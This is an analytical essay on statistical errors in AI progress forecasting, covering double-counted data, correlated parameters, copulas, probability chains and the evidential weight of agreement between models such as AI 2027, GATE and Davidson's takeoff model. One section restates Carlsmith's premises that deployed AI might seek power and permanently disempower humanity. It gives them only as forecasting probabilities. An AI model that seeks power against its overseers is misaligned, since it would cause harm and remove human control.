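The mistake matters most for the less likely outcomes. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the reader has no other evidence, the calculation that assumes independence puts the probability of a doubling time above six months at about 0.03%. The correct calculation puts it at 1.6%, about 60 times as high. Someone planning for slow progress as well as fast would treat these two probabilities very differently.

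A fourth report from the same data would leave the standard error at 0.93 months. A separate measurement, weighted correctly, would lower it to 0.79 months, even if its own standard error were 1.5 months. These figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured how much of their error the real reports share, and METR's interval for the trend since 2023 implies a standard error of only about half a month, though that interval leaves out some sources of error, such as noise in the task lengths.

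### A parameter that passes from paper to paper

METR's series is fairly easy to trace because its users usually name it. Parameters taken from theoretical papers can be harder to trace. One example is r, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software efficiency eventually doubles for each doubling of research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1.

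*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sets r at 1.386, a value taken from a paper by Chan and colleagues on "intelligence explosions", in which AI-driven research achieves years of progress in months. Chan and colleagues have central estimates of 1.40 for how strongly research labour speeds up progress and 1.01 for β, which measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.386. Chan and colleagues build on estimates of r by Ho and Whitfill and on an analysis of the feedback loop by Davidson and colleagues. Li and colleagues add no data on r and state that they use the values only as an illustration, but someone who saw the number in several of these papers might think that several teams had measured it.

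Their calculation shows how much depends on the interval around such a number. They start with software that is doubling every 4.5 months, which is a growth rate g of 0.154 a month. In the simplest version of the model, software quality becomes infinite after

1 / (β(r − 1)g)

months. With r at 1.386 this is 16.65 months. Chan and colleagues regard the infinity as the point where the equation stops working, and don't offer it as a prediction. If r were 1.2, the same formula would give 32 months, and if it were 1.1, 64 months. At 1 or below, the explosion never comes. A paper that passes on 1.386 without an interval hides all of these possibilities.

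Li and colleagues also prove that when β(r − 1) is uncertain and values close to zero are possible, the average waiting time can be infinite even if an explosion is certain to come eventually. For example, suppose β(r − 1) is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.78. The midpoint is 0.39, the value they use, so the median wait in the simple formula is still 16.65 months. But there is now a 7% chance of waiting more than ten years, and the rare, extremely long waits make the average infinite.

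Definitions can also get lost. "Doubling every 4.5 months" could describe the growth rate at the start or the time the first doubling takes, which is shorter because growth is accelerating. The second reading makes the wait 19 months, and a third way of matching the equation to the same doubling time makes it 11.54 months. Li and colleagues explain these conventions and say which one they use, but a later author who copied only the two numbers, 1.386 and 4.5 months, could get any of the three dates.

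### Why forecasters share a source

It can still be reasonable to use METR's series. METR describes building tasks and timing people on them as very expensive, which helps explain why there are so few alternatives. A forecaster who avoided the series to stay independent would often have to use something worse. If three forecasters ignored METR and made separate guesses about the doubling time, each with a standard error of three months, their average would have a standard error of 1.7 months, compared with 0.93 for the three reports that share METR's data. It would take 11 such guesses to beat those reports. Each forecaster's own model would also be less accurate.

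A shared source can also improve because many people use it. Several people have reanalysed METR's data with other curves, and METR itself found that reasonable alternatives would lower the horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Such a reanalysis can expose a mistake in the fitting, like the one METR corrected in March, but not errors in the task times themselves.

When everyone relies on one source, its errors can be harder to find. Greenberg suggests that the belief about β-amyloid may have spread because each researcher had something to gain by accepting the common view, which then made it harder for later researchers to find out whether it was sound. Forecasters who all use METR's series have a similar reason not to pay for a second one. This is an argument for collecting more data, but forecasters can keep using METR's figures in the meantime. The double counting happens when someone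 combines the forecasts. A reader who knows that Kokotajlo's four months and Lifland's 4.5 both come from METR can count the measurement once and still learn from the half-month difference, which reflects how long each expects the recent pace to last.

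## Drawing related parameters as if they were unrelated

A model that counts each measurement only once can still give the wrong range of dates. The range also depends on the joint distribution, which is the probability distribution over all the parameters together, including how they vary with one another.

### Links in the world and links in knowledge

Two parameters can be correlated because the same cause affects both. If investors become more enthusiastic about AI, companies will probably spend more on chips and hire more researchers. This correlation exists in the world, and someone with enough years of data could measure it.

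Parameters can also be correlated because the same evidence or the same person informs both. The AI Futures Model, for example, has one parameter, β, for how much harder software improvements become, and another for the number of times research taste doubles with each doubling of effective compute. Both are constants, so no outside cause makes them rise and fall together, but a modeller might estimate both from the past growth of software efficiency. If efficiency really grew at half the assumed rate, both estimates are too low. The true β is twice the estimate, because under steady growth β equals the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of efficiency. The true gain in taste per doubling is also higher than estimated, because the same improvement in taste took fewer doublings of effective compute.

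Measuring software efficiency more accurately would correct both estimates and remove this link. The link through investors would remain even if today's spending were measured better, because investors' enthusiasm next year will still affect both chips and staff.

Kokotajlo noticed a link of the second kind in his December 2025 forecast. Replacing his accelerating time-horizon trend with a steady exponential one moved his forecast for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034, with his other parameters unchanged. He wasn't sure he should leave them unchanged, because a different trend would change how he interpreted long horizons, and therefore his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need.

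### Covariance in a product of three factors

For two uncertain quantities X and Y,

Var(X + Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) + 2ρσ_Xσ_Y

where ρ is now the correlation between two parameters, and ρσ_Xσ_Y is their covariance. Drawing X and Y independently sets the last term to zero.

Models of AI progress often multiply their parameters. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) calculates the effective compute of the largest training run by multiplying software quality, computing power per dollar and dollars spent. The logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms, so the variance formula for sums applies to the logs.

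Suppose a modeller's distribution for each of the three factors in some future year is lognormal, meaning that the factor's logarithm is normally distributed, and that the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5. The 5th and 95th percentiles of a normal distribution are 3.29 standard deviations apart, so the 95th percentile of each factor is e^(3.29 × 0.5), or about 5, times its 5th. If the factors are independent, the log of their product has a variance of 3 × 0.25, or 0.75, and a standard deviation of 0.87. The 95th percentile of the product is then e^(3.29 × 0.87), or about 17, times its 5th.

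If each pair of logs has a correlation of 0.6, each of the three pairs adds 2 × 0.6 × 0.25, or 0.3, to the variance, which rises to 1.65. The 95th percentile is then about 68 times the 5th. Davidson's rough average for growth in effective compute without help from AI is half an order of magnitude a year. At that rate, the wider range covers 3.7 years of progress and the narrower one 2.5.

The median of the product is the same in both cases. The differences are in the outcomes far from it:

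| Chance that the product exceeds its median by a factor of | Independent draws | Correlation of 0.6 | How many times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 21% | 29% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 3.2% | 10.5% | 3.3 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 3.7% | 9 |
| 20 | 0.03% | 1.0% | 36 |

Henke (2024), in *Improvements on the Development of Correlated Input Variables for Monte Carlo Simulation*, describes the same pattern in project cost estimates, where the error from a wrong correlation generally grows with distance from the 50% level. A forecaster who publishes only a median may never notice the problem. But correlation does change the mean of the product, which is 1.5 times its median with independent draws and 2.3 times with the correlated ones.

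A correlation matters most if both parameters strongly affect the result. METR's eight-parameter model has 28 pairs of parameters, but METR found that only two parameters delay its forecast much: how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how slowly capability turns into automated work. If METR could estimate only one correlation, the one between these two would be the obvious choice.

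### Ratios and differences

When a model subtracts one quantity from another, the covariance term changes sign:

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2ρσ_Xσ_Y

The same is true of division, which subtracts logs. If two lognormal factors each have a log standard deviation of 0.5, the 95th percentile of their ratio is about 10 times the 5th when the factors are independent, but only 4.4 times when their correlation is 0.6. Ignoring the correlation in this case overstates the uncertainty.

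The taste parameter and β, for example, both depend on the estimate of how fast software has grown. After AI takes over all the research, improvements in taste alone make progress accelerate if taste doubles more than β times for each doubling of effective compute, that is, if the ratio of the two is above 1. Suppose the modeller assumed that software and hardware had contributed equally to the growth of effective compute, but software had really grown half as fast. The true β is then twice the estimate, and the true gain in taste per doubling of effective compute is a third higher. The ratio falls by a third, whereas it would have halved if only β had been wrong. Drawing the two parameters independently would leave out this partial cancellation.

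A negative correlation between two parameters widens the range of their ratio. Davidson studies takeoff, the period between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Its length is roughly a distance (how many times more effective compute the later system needs) divided by a speed (how fast effective compute grows). If AI is easy to develop, the distance is probably shorter and the speed higher. With a correlation of −0.6 between them, the 95th percentile of the ratio in the example would be 19 times the 5th. So a modeller needs to know both the sign of the correlation and how the parameters enter the equations to tell whether independent draws give too narrow or too wide a range.

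### Chains of conditions

Some forecasts consist of a series of conditions that must all hold. If three conditions each have a 50% chance and are independent, the chance of all three is 12.5%. If they always hold or fail together, it is 50%. It can also be zero, for example if the second condition holds only when the first fails.

These limits are the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For n conditions with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance that all of them hold is at least

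p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)

or zero if that is negative, and at most the smallest of the probabilities. The bounds are most useful when every condition is likely. Three conditions at 90% give a chance between 70% and 90%, whatever the dependence.

When events share a common cause, the probability that they all happen usually lies somewhere between the figure for independent events and the upper bound. Suppose making AI safe is equally likely to be hard or easy, and each of three steps towards a disaster has an 80% chance if AI safety is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. Suppose also that the steps are otherwise independent. Each step then has a 50% chance overall. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³, or 26%, which is more than twice the 12.5% from multiplying the three 50% chances together.

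For two events that either happen or don't, Privault (2026) defines correlation in terms of the difference between the chance that both happen and the product of their separate chances. In this example, two steps happen together 34% of the time, compared with 25% if they were independent, and their correlation is 0.36. This fairly modest correlation doubles the chance of the disaster.

Multiplying conditional probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened, gives the exact joint probability for any kind of dependence. The first step has a 50% chance. If it happens, safety is more likely to be hard, so the chance of the second rises to 68%. If both happen, the third has a 76% chance. The product is 26%.

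### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates the risk that AI systems seeking power in unintended ways will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. It uses a chain of probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People will be able to build and afford AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its strategic situation | 65% |
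| They will have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
| Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do great damage, such as $1 trillion worth | 65% |
| This will go as far as permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity | 40% |
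| That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of the six probabilities is about 5%. If they were unconditional, the Fréchet bounds would allow a joint probability anywhere from 0% to 40%. Because they are conditional, their product is the joint probability, and nobody needs to estimate a correlation.

This works only if people answer the conditional question, which is difficult. For the fifth premise, they have to imagine that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, and then consider what else is probably true in that world. Safety methods may have turned out worse than expected, and companies may have deployed the systems despite warnings. Both would make the fifth premise more likely. Someone who instead relies on a general impression of how likely AI is to disempower humanity will probably give too low a figure. In the three-step example,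 that person would answer 50% each time instead of 50%, 68% and 76%.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a related mistake, the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone splits a claim into many steps, gives each a moderate probability and gets a low total. Small errors in the same direction compound. If Carlsmith's first five figures were 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, the product would be 10%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

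Conditioning can also lower a probability. A trillion dollars of damage might lead governments to shut the systems down, which would make the fifth premise less likely. So a low answer doesn't prove that the respondent ignored the condition, but they should be able to explain how the earlier premises affected it.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson ran 10,000 simulations and specified correlations between the parameters. The strongest was between the growth rates of different kinds of AI investment. If spending on software research grows quickly, he also expects spending on hardware research to grow quickly. He set a medium correlation between the amount of training AI needs to perform all cognitive tasks and the gap between that amount and the amount needed for 20% of them. If full automation requires a very expensive kind of training, cheaper training is more likely to be enough for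 the first 20%. He also set a medium correlation between low training requirements and fast investment growth, because spending would start from a lower base.

He thinks he probably made the correlations too strong, which exaggerates the extreme outcomes. But he also gave each parameter a "conservative" and an "aggressive" value and never sampled beyond them, which has the opposite effect. The instructions for the model's code, in Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, instead describe these values as the 5th and 95th percentiles, which would put one draw in ten outside the range. The two descriptions may refer to different versions of the code, which is marked as unfinished. Anyone reproducing the tails would need to find out which version produced the published results.

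Evidence about the present also links parameters in Davidson's model. Some combinations of parameters imply that AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development, which it could not do in 2023, so Davidson rejected them and redrew the parameters. For instance, a low training requirement can't go with a large distance, because the 20% point would then already have passed. Redrawing reduced the median distance from 10,000 times as much effective compute to about 2,000 times, which shows that dependence can move the middle of a distribution as well as its tails.

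He did not redraw the training requirement itself, because he had taken its distribution from Ajeya Cotra's older model, which already accounted for the fact that transformative AI did not seem close. Redrawing it would have counted the same evidence twice.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses two methods to predict when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One method starts when AI reaches a top score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds the time needed to close the remaining gaps, such as handling large codebases and working without feedback. The simulation draws the gap sizes with a positive correlation because Lifland and Jurkovic think that if one ability is hard to achieve, the others probably are too.

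Lifland's estimates show how much this could matter. Leaving aside the time-horizon gap, he estimated six gaps, with medians of 3, 6, 1.4, 1.7, 6.9 and 5.5 months at the 2024 pace of progress. If the gaps were perfectly correlated, each percentile of the total would be the sum of the separate percentiles, giving a 10th percentile of 4.3 months, a median of 24.5 and a 90th percentile of 151. If they were independent, the chance of a total of 4.3 months or less would be under about 3%, because all six gaps would have to be below 4.3 months. Such an early date is therefore at least three times as likely under perfect correlation. The actual correlation is presumably in between.

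Drawing the gaps independently would also raise the median of their total. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal points out that the median of a sum of lognormal quantities is larger than the sum of their medians. This happens because, with several independent gaps, at least one is often very long.

The other method extends the time-horizon trend. According to titotal, a computational physicist, it draws parameters from lognormal distributions but originally fixed the starting horizon at 15 minutes. In the runs where progress speeds up, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, also a fixed rate. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, whatever the starting horizon.

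A Reddit user tested this by lowering the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. That adds about 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a steady 4.5 months each. Yet the most likely date for the superhuman coder was in 2026, and the median was 2035. The absurd result came from changing one parameter while leaving a related one alone. In his section of a document written with Jurkovic, Lifland explains that anyone who greatly lowers the starting horizon should also lower the probability that progress is already speeding up. In his May 2025 update, he made that probability rise with the horizon, and this change moved the method's median five months later.

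### Early dates and fast takeoffs

The AI Futures Model correlates the parameters for how quickly coding ability improves with those for research taste. With Lifland's parameters, 17% of all simulations have a takeoff at least as fast as the AI 2027 model's median case, measured by how sharply the doubling times of the research speed-up shorten. Among simulations that reach the superhuman coder in 2027, the share is 35%.

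An early date and such a fast takeoff are therefore about twice as likely to occur together as they would be if they were independent. If 10% of simulations were early, for example, 3.5% would be both early and this fast, compared with 1.7% under independence. The difference matters for planning because this combination would leave the least time to prepare.

The specified correlation accounts for only part of the relationship between the date the superhuman coder arrives and the speed of takeoff. Some parameters increase the effects of automation both before and after that date, so the two would be related even if the computer drew every parameter independently. To find out how much the correlation contributes, a modeller would have to set it to zero and run the simulations again.

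Kokotajlo doubts that early dates go with fast takeoffs. If advanced AI arrives late, companies will have accumulated huge amounts of computing power. He also suspects that the first methods to succeed will use that power inefficiently, which would leave a lot of room for quick improvement. On this view, a late arrival could lead to an extremely fast takeoff.

Davidson's results partly support both views. When he lowered the median training requirement by a factor of 100,000, the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2033 and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7. But when he held the requirement fixed and increased the distance from 20% automation to full automation, takeoff became slower and full automation came sooner, because partly capable AI had more time to speed up research. Whether an earlier date goes with a faster takeoff therefore depends on which parameter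 makes the date earlier. Neither model includes every reason for a link, and nobody has observed a takeoff, so Kokotajlo's doubt is reasonable.

### Rank correlation and copulas

Modellers usually choose a range for each parameter first and add the correlations afterwards. Rank correlation makes this easier because it depends only on the order of the values, not on their units or the shapes of the distributions. It is 1 if the highest draw of one parameter comes with the highest draw of the other, the second highest with the second highest, and so on. The code for Davidson's model uses rank correlations.

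The Iman-Conover method is a common way to produce correlated draws. The computer first draws a separate list of values for each parameter. It then creates a table of random numbers with the desired correlation and, as aggregate's *Working With Samples* explains, reorders each list to match the order of a column in the table. If the third number in a column is the largest, the parameter's largest value moves to third place. Reordering changes only how the values are combined, so each parameter keeps its original distribution.

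A copula is a more general tool. MathWorks, in *Generate Correlated Samples Using Copulas*, defines copulas as functions that describe the dependence between variables, which lets a modeller choose each variable's distribution separately. With the most familiar type, the Gaussian copula, the computer draws correlated values from a normal distribution, converts each to a percentile, and looks up the value at that percentile in the parameter's own distribution. The textbook chapter *Copulas* explains that the parameters are independent when the correlations are zero and come closer to moving in perfect step as the correlations approach 1.

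Two copulas with the same correlation can give different chances of parameters being extreme together. With a Gaussian copula and a correlation of 0.6, the chance that one parameter is extreme when the other is extreme shrinks towards zero as the values considered become more extreme. With a t copula, which comes from a distribution with heavier tails, that chance stays above zero. It approaches 37% at the same correlation and three degrees of freedom (a setting for how heavy the tails are). The t copula might suit parameters that a single disaster could push to their limits together, such as chip supply and investment after a war over Taiwan. There is too little historical data to choose between the two copulas empirically.

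### Bounds that assume nothing about dependence

The Fréchet bounds apply to chains of conditions, and similar bounds exist for products. In the three-factor example, each factor has a one-in-60 chance of being more than 2.9 times its median. However the factors depend on each other, the chance that at least one of them is that high is at most three in 60, or 5%. So in at least 95% of cases, the product is less than 2.9³ (about 24) times its median.

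With independent draws, the 95th percentile is 4.2 times the median. It rises to 8.3 times the median at a correlation of 0.6 and 12 times at a correlation of 1. Some unusual forms of dependence could push this percentile higher than perfect correlation does. Specialists use a numerical method, the rearrangement algorithm, to find tighter bounds than this simple argument gives.

Such bounds are safe but often too wide to be useful. They allow for patterns of dependence that nobody believes in, such as three factors that are related only in the worst 5% of cases. Modellers can still use them to check whether dependence could change a decision. If the decision would be the same at 4 times the median and at 24 times, they don't need to estimate the correlation.

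### Is a guessed correlation better than zero?

Modellers who draw parameters independently could argue that they have no data on the correlations, and that guessing them would add made-up numbers to the model. The AI Futures Model's 33 parameters form 528 pairs, and nobody could estimate that many correlations carefully.

But setting a correlation to zero is also a guess. Under a Gaussian copula, a zero correlation between spending on AI chips and research spending means that if chip spending turns out to be above the forecaster's median, the chance that research spending is also above its median is still exactly 50%. If the forecaster thinks that chance is nearer 70%, the correlation is about 0.6. Crystal Ball Services, which sells simulation software, lists asking experts for this kind of probability as one of three approaches from Clemen and Reilly (1999). Another is to give an expert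 the value of one quantity and ask what they now expect of the other. The third is to ask experts to estimate the correlation directly, if they know enough statistics. Clemen and Reilly acknowledge that relying on experts for this may seem "a tall order", and they ran a small pilot study to test the accuracy of the methods.

A guess at the correlation can be inaccurate and still be better than assuming zero. Suppose the true correlation in the three-factor example is between 0.2 and 0.8. The true ratio of the 95th to the 5th percentile is then between 29 and 99. A guess of 0.5 gives 56, which is wrong by a factor of less than two at either end. Assuming zero gives 17, which is below that range and could be almost six times too low. Zero is the better choice only if the true correlation is below about 0.23.

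Leaving some correlations at zero can also contradict the others. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.62. A modeller who entered the first two and left the third at zero would be specifying a joint distribution that can't exist.

The number of pairs is a more serious problem, but modellers can reduce it by putting parameters into groups. Epoch AI's code does this with a table of correlations between groups. Most pairs include at least one parameter that hardly affects the predicted date, so modellers would get most of the benefit by carefully estimating the correlations for the few influential pairs.

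The objection is strongest when even the sign of the correlation is uncertain, as it is for early dates and fast takeoffs, because zero may then be a sensible middle value. But a single simulation at zero would hide the disagreement, and a planner who agrees with Kokotajlo would prepare for a different combination of date and takeoff speed than one who accepts the AI Futures Model's default. Also running the model with a positive and a negative correlation would show how much the disagreement affects the forecast.

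## When agreement between models counts as evidence

Running a model with a different correlation changes its inputs but leaves its equations as they were. To check the equations, forecasters compare one model's result with another's, and readers usually find a conclusion more convincing if several methods support it. The argument from agreement has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Several methods point to earlier dates for advanced AI.
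2. The methods are independent of one another.
3. Independent methods would seldom agree on something false.
4. So the earlier dates are well supported.

Sarma and colleagues argue this way in their RAND review of forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and the reviewers write that consistency "across independent methods strengthens the signal". They rate this shift as highly robust, on a scale that covers consistency and independence but not accuracy. They give any specific date a low rating.

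The same review finds "few independent models and modelers" among forecasts based on computing power. The two statements are compatible, because a survey of thousands of researchers could be independent of a computing model even if all the computing models came from one family. But the reviewers also use "independent" loosely. They cite an "independent European policy assessment" that considered AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. RAND published that assessment too, and the reviewers say it examined "the same evidence", so it could catch mistakes in the first reading but could not add new observations.

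The methods agree much more about direction than about dates. The survey median moved from 2060 to 2047, while newer data moved the central estimates of computing models from about 2040 to about 2030. Both changes imply that the earlier forecasts were too late, but the new dates are still about 17 years apart.

### Have the forecasts all moved earlier?

Users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, predict when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI system. Among other things, the system must solve maths problems from the SAT, an American college entrance test, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In early 2020, the median forecast was 2050, according to The Decoder. It later moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year.

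The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) then reversed direction and moved later. It was October 2026 when 1,581 people had made forecasts and April 2027 when 1,674 had. By about the middle of 2026, it was June 2028.

A median should move later when the expected date approaches and nothing has happened, so this is only an apparent counterexample to the first premise. The forecast with the October 2026 median gave a 25% chance of arrival by September 2025 and a 75% chance by May 2029. If someone held that forecast and learned only that the system had not arrived by mid-2026, interpolating between those points would put their new median around the end of 2028. The actual new median was about six months earlier, so the later date is not evidence that forecasters had become more sceptical about AI.

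The AI Futures Project's revision is a better counterexample, because the dates it moved were still in the future. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives its two main forecasters' median dates for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
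| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |

Both men moved their forecasts later between April 2025 and January 2026. The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, put full coding automation three to five years later than its predecessor had. Its makers attribute more of that change to better modelling than to new evidence about AI. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved both men's medians earlier by about a year and a half.

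Sarma and colleagues argue in a footnote on Kokotajlo's revision that 2030 is still far earlier than the dates of 2050 or later that were common five years before. Their point is fair, since Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018 and Lifland's was 2060 in 2021.

Other forecasters changed their timelines in a similar pattern. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks 15 forecasters, counting Metaculus as one. Most moved their forecasts earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, the Metaculus community, Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford moved theirs later, along with Kokotajlo and Lifland, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier. Someone who checked in late 2025 could have used the same argument from agreement to support later dates.

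The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has continued to forecast late dates for AGI. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do agree, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Multiplying the experts' 80% by the 50% chance implied by their median year gives only about a 40% chance by 2050. Under the panel's demanding definition, AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

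These answers give a late date, but without earlier answers we can't tell whether that date has moved. The panel did raise its estimate of how important AI will be in 2040. On a ten-level scale, the experts who answered both times went from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89.

The first premise is true of the general direction since 2020, but it was false for much of 2025 and doesn't extend to a shared date.

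### A family tree of AI models

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the computing power of machines with the number of operations the brain performs each second, and predicted human-level machines by 2010. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same approach in about 2000, and each predicted the late 2020s.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, known as "biological anchors", kept the comparison with the brain but estimated the computing power needed to train a comparable AI system, not just to run it. Later models kept some parts of hers and replaced others. Epoch's 2025 model GATE, for example, combines a forecast of AI capabilities with a model of the whole economy.

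| Model | What it inherited | What was new | Median date at or near release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (2020) | Comparison with the brain | Computing power needed for training; an allowance for better algorithms | 2050 |
| Davidson's takeoff model (2023) | Cotra's estimate of the training requirement | AI speeds up research before it can do all of it | early 2040s |
| Epoch's Direct Approach (2023) | The rule that AI arrives when developers can afford the training | A scaling law for text replaces the brain | 2036 |
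| GATE (2025) | Cotra's method for the training requirement; gradual automation of research, as in Davidson's model | The wider economy | 2034 |
| AI Futures Model (2025) | Growth in effective compute; AI that speeds up its own development | METR's time horizons replace the brain; research taste | 2029 or 2030, depending on the forecaster |

The dates refer to different milestones, and the last row is for the Automated Coder, which should arrive before AI that can do everything. But the table still shows which errors several models could share. If the brain is a poor guide to how much training AI needs, the dates from Cotra's, Davidson's and GATE's models are all suspect. The Direct Approach and the AI Futures Model don't use the brain, so comparing their dates with the others could reveal that mistake.

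All five models assume that enough effective compute will produce the capabilities in question, so none of them could reveal a mistake in that assumption. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, rejects it for current language models because he thinks they lack an internal model of the world and the ability to plan. If he is right, all five dates are probably too early, however closely they agree. Hadshar put superforecasters' inputs into two of the models, but this did not change the assumption.

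The same new information can also shift several models' forecasts at once. Computing power and algorithms both improved faster than Cotra and Davidson had expected. When other analysts put the newer figures into Davidson's model, its forecast date moved to the late 2020s or early 2030s, and similar updates moved Cotra's date earlier too. Both shifts reflect the same discovery about the pace of progress, so they count as one piece of evidence rather than two.

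The people overlap as well. Eight of the 15 forecasters that FutureSearch tracks helped to build the *AI 2027* scenario or one of the models. Five of them worked on *AI 2027* or its timelines forecast (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Nikola Jurkovic and FutureSearch itself), Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil worked on GATE, and the eighth is Cotra.

Some forecasters have described influencing one another. Lifland recalls that his median moved from 2038 to 2035 in 2024 at least partly because he spent time around people who expected AI sooner. Kokotajlo's moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because an argument by Lifland and Jurkovic convinced him. The medians of Kokotajlo and Lifland were 31 years apart in 2021 and three years apart by April 2025. The argument may have been good, and both men also cite evidence, such as test scores that surprised Lifland. But their agreement is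 weaker evidence than it would be if they had never met.

The surveys and Metaculus are outside this group of related models, so they best support the claim that the methods are independent. But their respondents can still read the models, follow the same news and see METR's series. The second premise is therefore partly true, and the remaining question is how strongly agreement between partly independent methods counts as evidence.

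### What a second report adds

Suppose a model predicts "early" with a probability of 0.8 if AI will come early, and 0.3 if it won't. One prediction of "early" multiplies the odds that AI will come early by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. If a second model is equally good and independent, the same prediction from it multiplies the odds by 2.7 again, for a combined factor of about 7.1.

Now suppose the second modeller copies the first result with probability c and otherwise works independently. Once the first model has reported "early", the second also reports it with probability c + 0.8(1 − c) if early is true and c + 0.3(1 − c) if it is false. When c is one half, these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.65. The second report then multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.65, or about 1.4, and the two reports together multiply them by about 3.7.

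| Chance that the second report is a copy | Two reports of "early" multiply the odds by | Probability of "early", starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.1 | 88% |
| 25% | 4.8 | 83% |
| 50% | 3.7 | 79% |
| 75% | 3.1 | 75% |
| 100% | 2.7 | 73% |

The difference grows with more models. Five independent reports of "early" multiply the odds by 135, but if each of the last four has a 50% chance of being a copy of the first, the five together multiply the odds by 9.8.

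If a second model disagrees with the first, it can't be a copy, so its report counts as much as an independent model's. When the first reports "early" and the second reports "late", the second report multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.7, or 0.29, which more than cancels the first. Where forecasters copy one another, one who disagrees with the rest therefore gives readers more information than one who agrees. The dissenter can still be wrong, and this calculation assumes that both models are equally good.

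Copying simplifies what happens in AI forecasting, where modellers borrow assumptions more often than results. A shared assumption limits how much agreement can prove. Suppose that if early dates are false, there is a 10% chance that a shared mistake will make every model report "early" anyway. The probability that all the models report "early" is then at least 0.1 if early dates are false, and at most 1 if they are true. Their agreement can therefore multiply the odds of early dates by no more than 10, even with 100 models.

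The third premise, that independent methods seldom agree on something false, holds up well in this example. Two independent models both falsely report "early" only 9% of the time, and five do so 0.2% of the time. A 50% chance that one copies the other raises the two-model rate to 19.5%. But agreement between independent models is evidence for "early" only if each is more likely to report "early" when it is true than when it is false. If each model reported "early" 80% of the time whether or not it was true, any number of independent reports would leave the odds unchanged.

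### Robust results and false models

Biologists and philosophers debated whether agreement between models is evidence long before anyone asked this about AI forecasts. Richard Levins, a population biologist, argued that it can be in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). Every model of a living population leaves things out, so a result might come from the biology or from the simplification. Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways but share a biological assumption. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", and used the term "robust theorem" for a result that all the models produce.

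One of his examples was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning they can live in a wide range of conditions. He derived this claim from three models with different mathematics. If only one model had produced it, a biologist might suspect that the result depended on that model's mathematics. Getting the same result from the other two makes that less likely.

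Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected to treating agreement between models as evidence in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1993). If one of the models is known to be true, a result they all imply must be true. But Levins was writing about models known to be false in some respect, and it isn't clear why several false models should be a guide to the truth. Their agreement might only reflect something they have in common. In the AI models, that could be the assumption about effective compute.

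Levins replied that his method separates the models' common core from the parts that vary. If a result follows from the core combined with every plausible version of the other parts, it follows from the core alone. Biologists still have to test the core by observation. This more modest claim suits AI forecasting well. When models that estimate the training requirement in different ways agree, that is a reason to think the choice of estimate matters little, but it doesn't support their shared assumption that enough training will produce the forecast capabilities.

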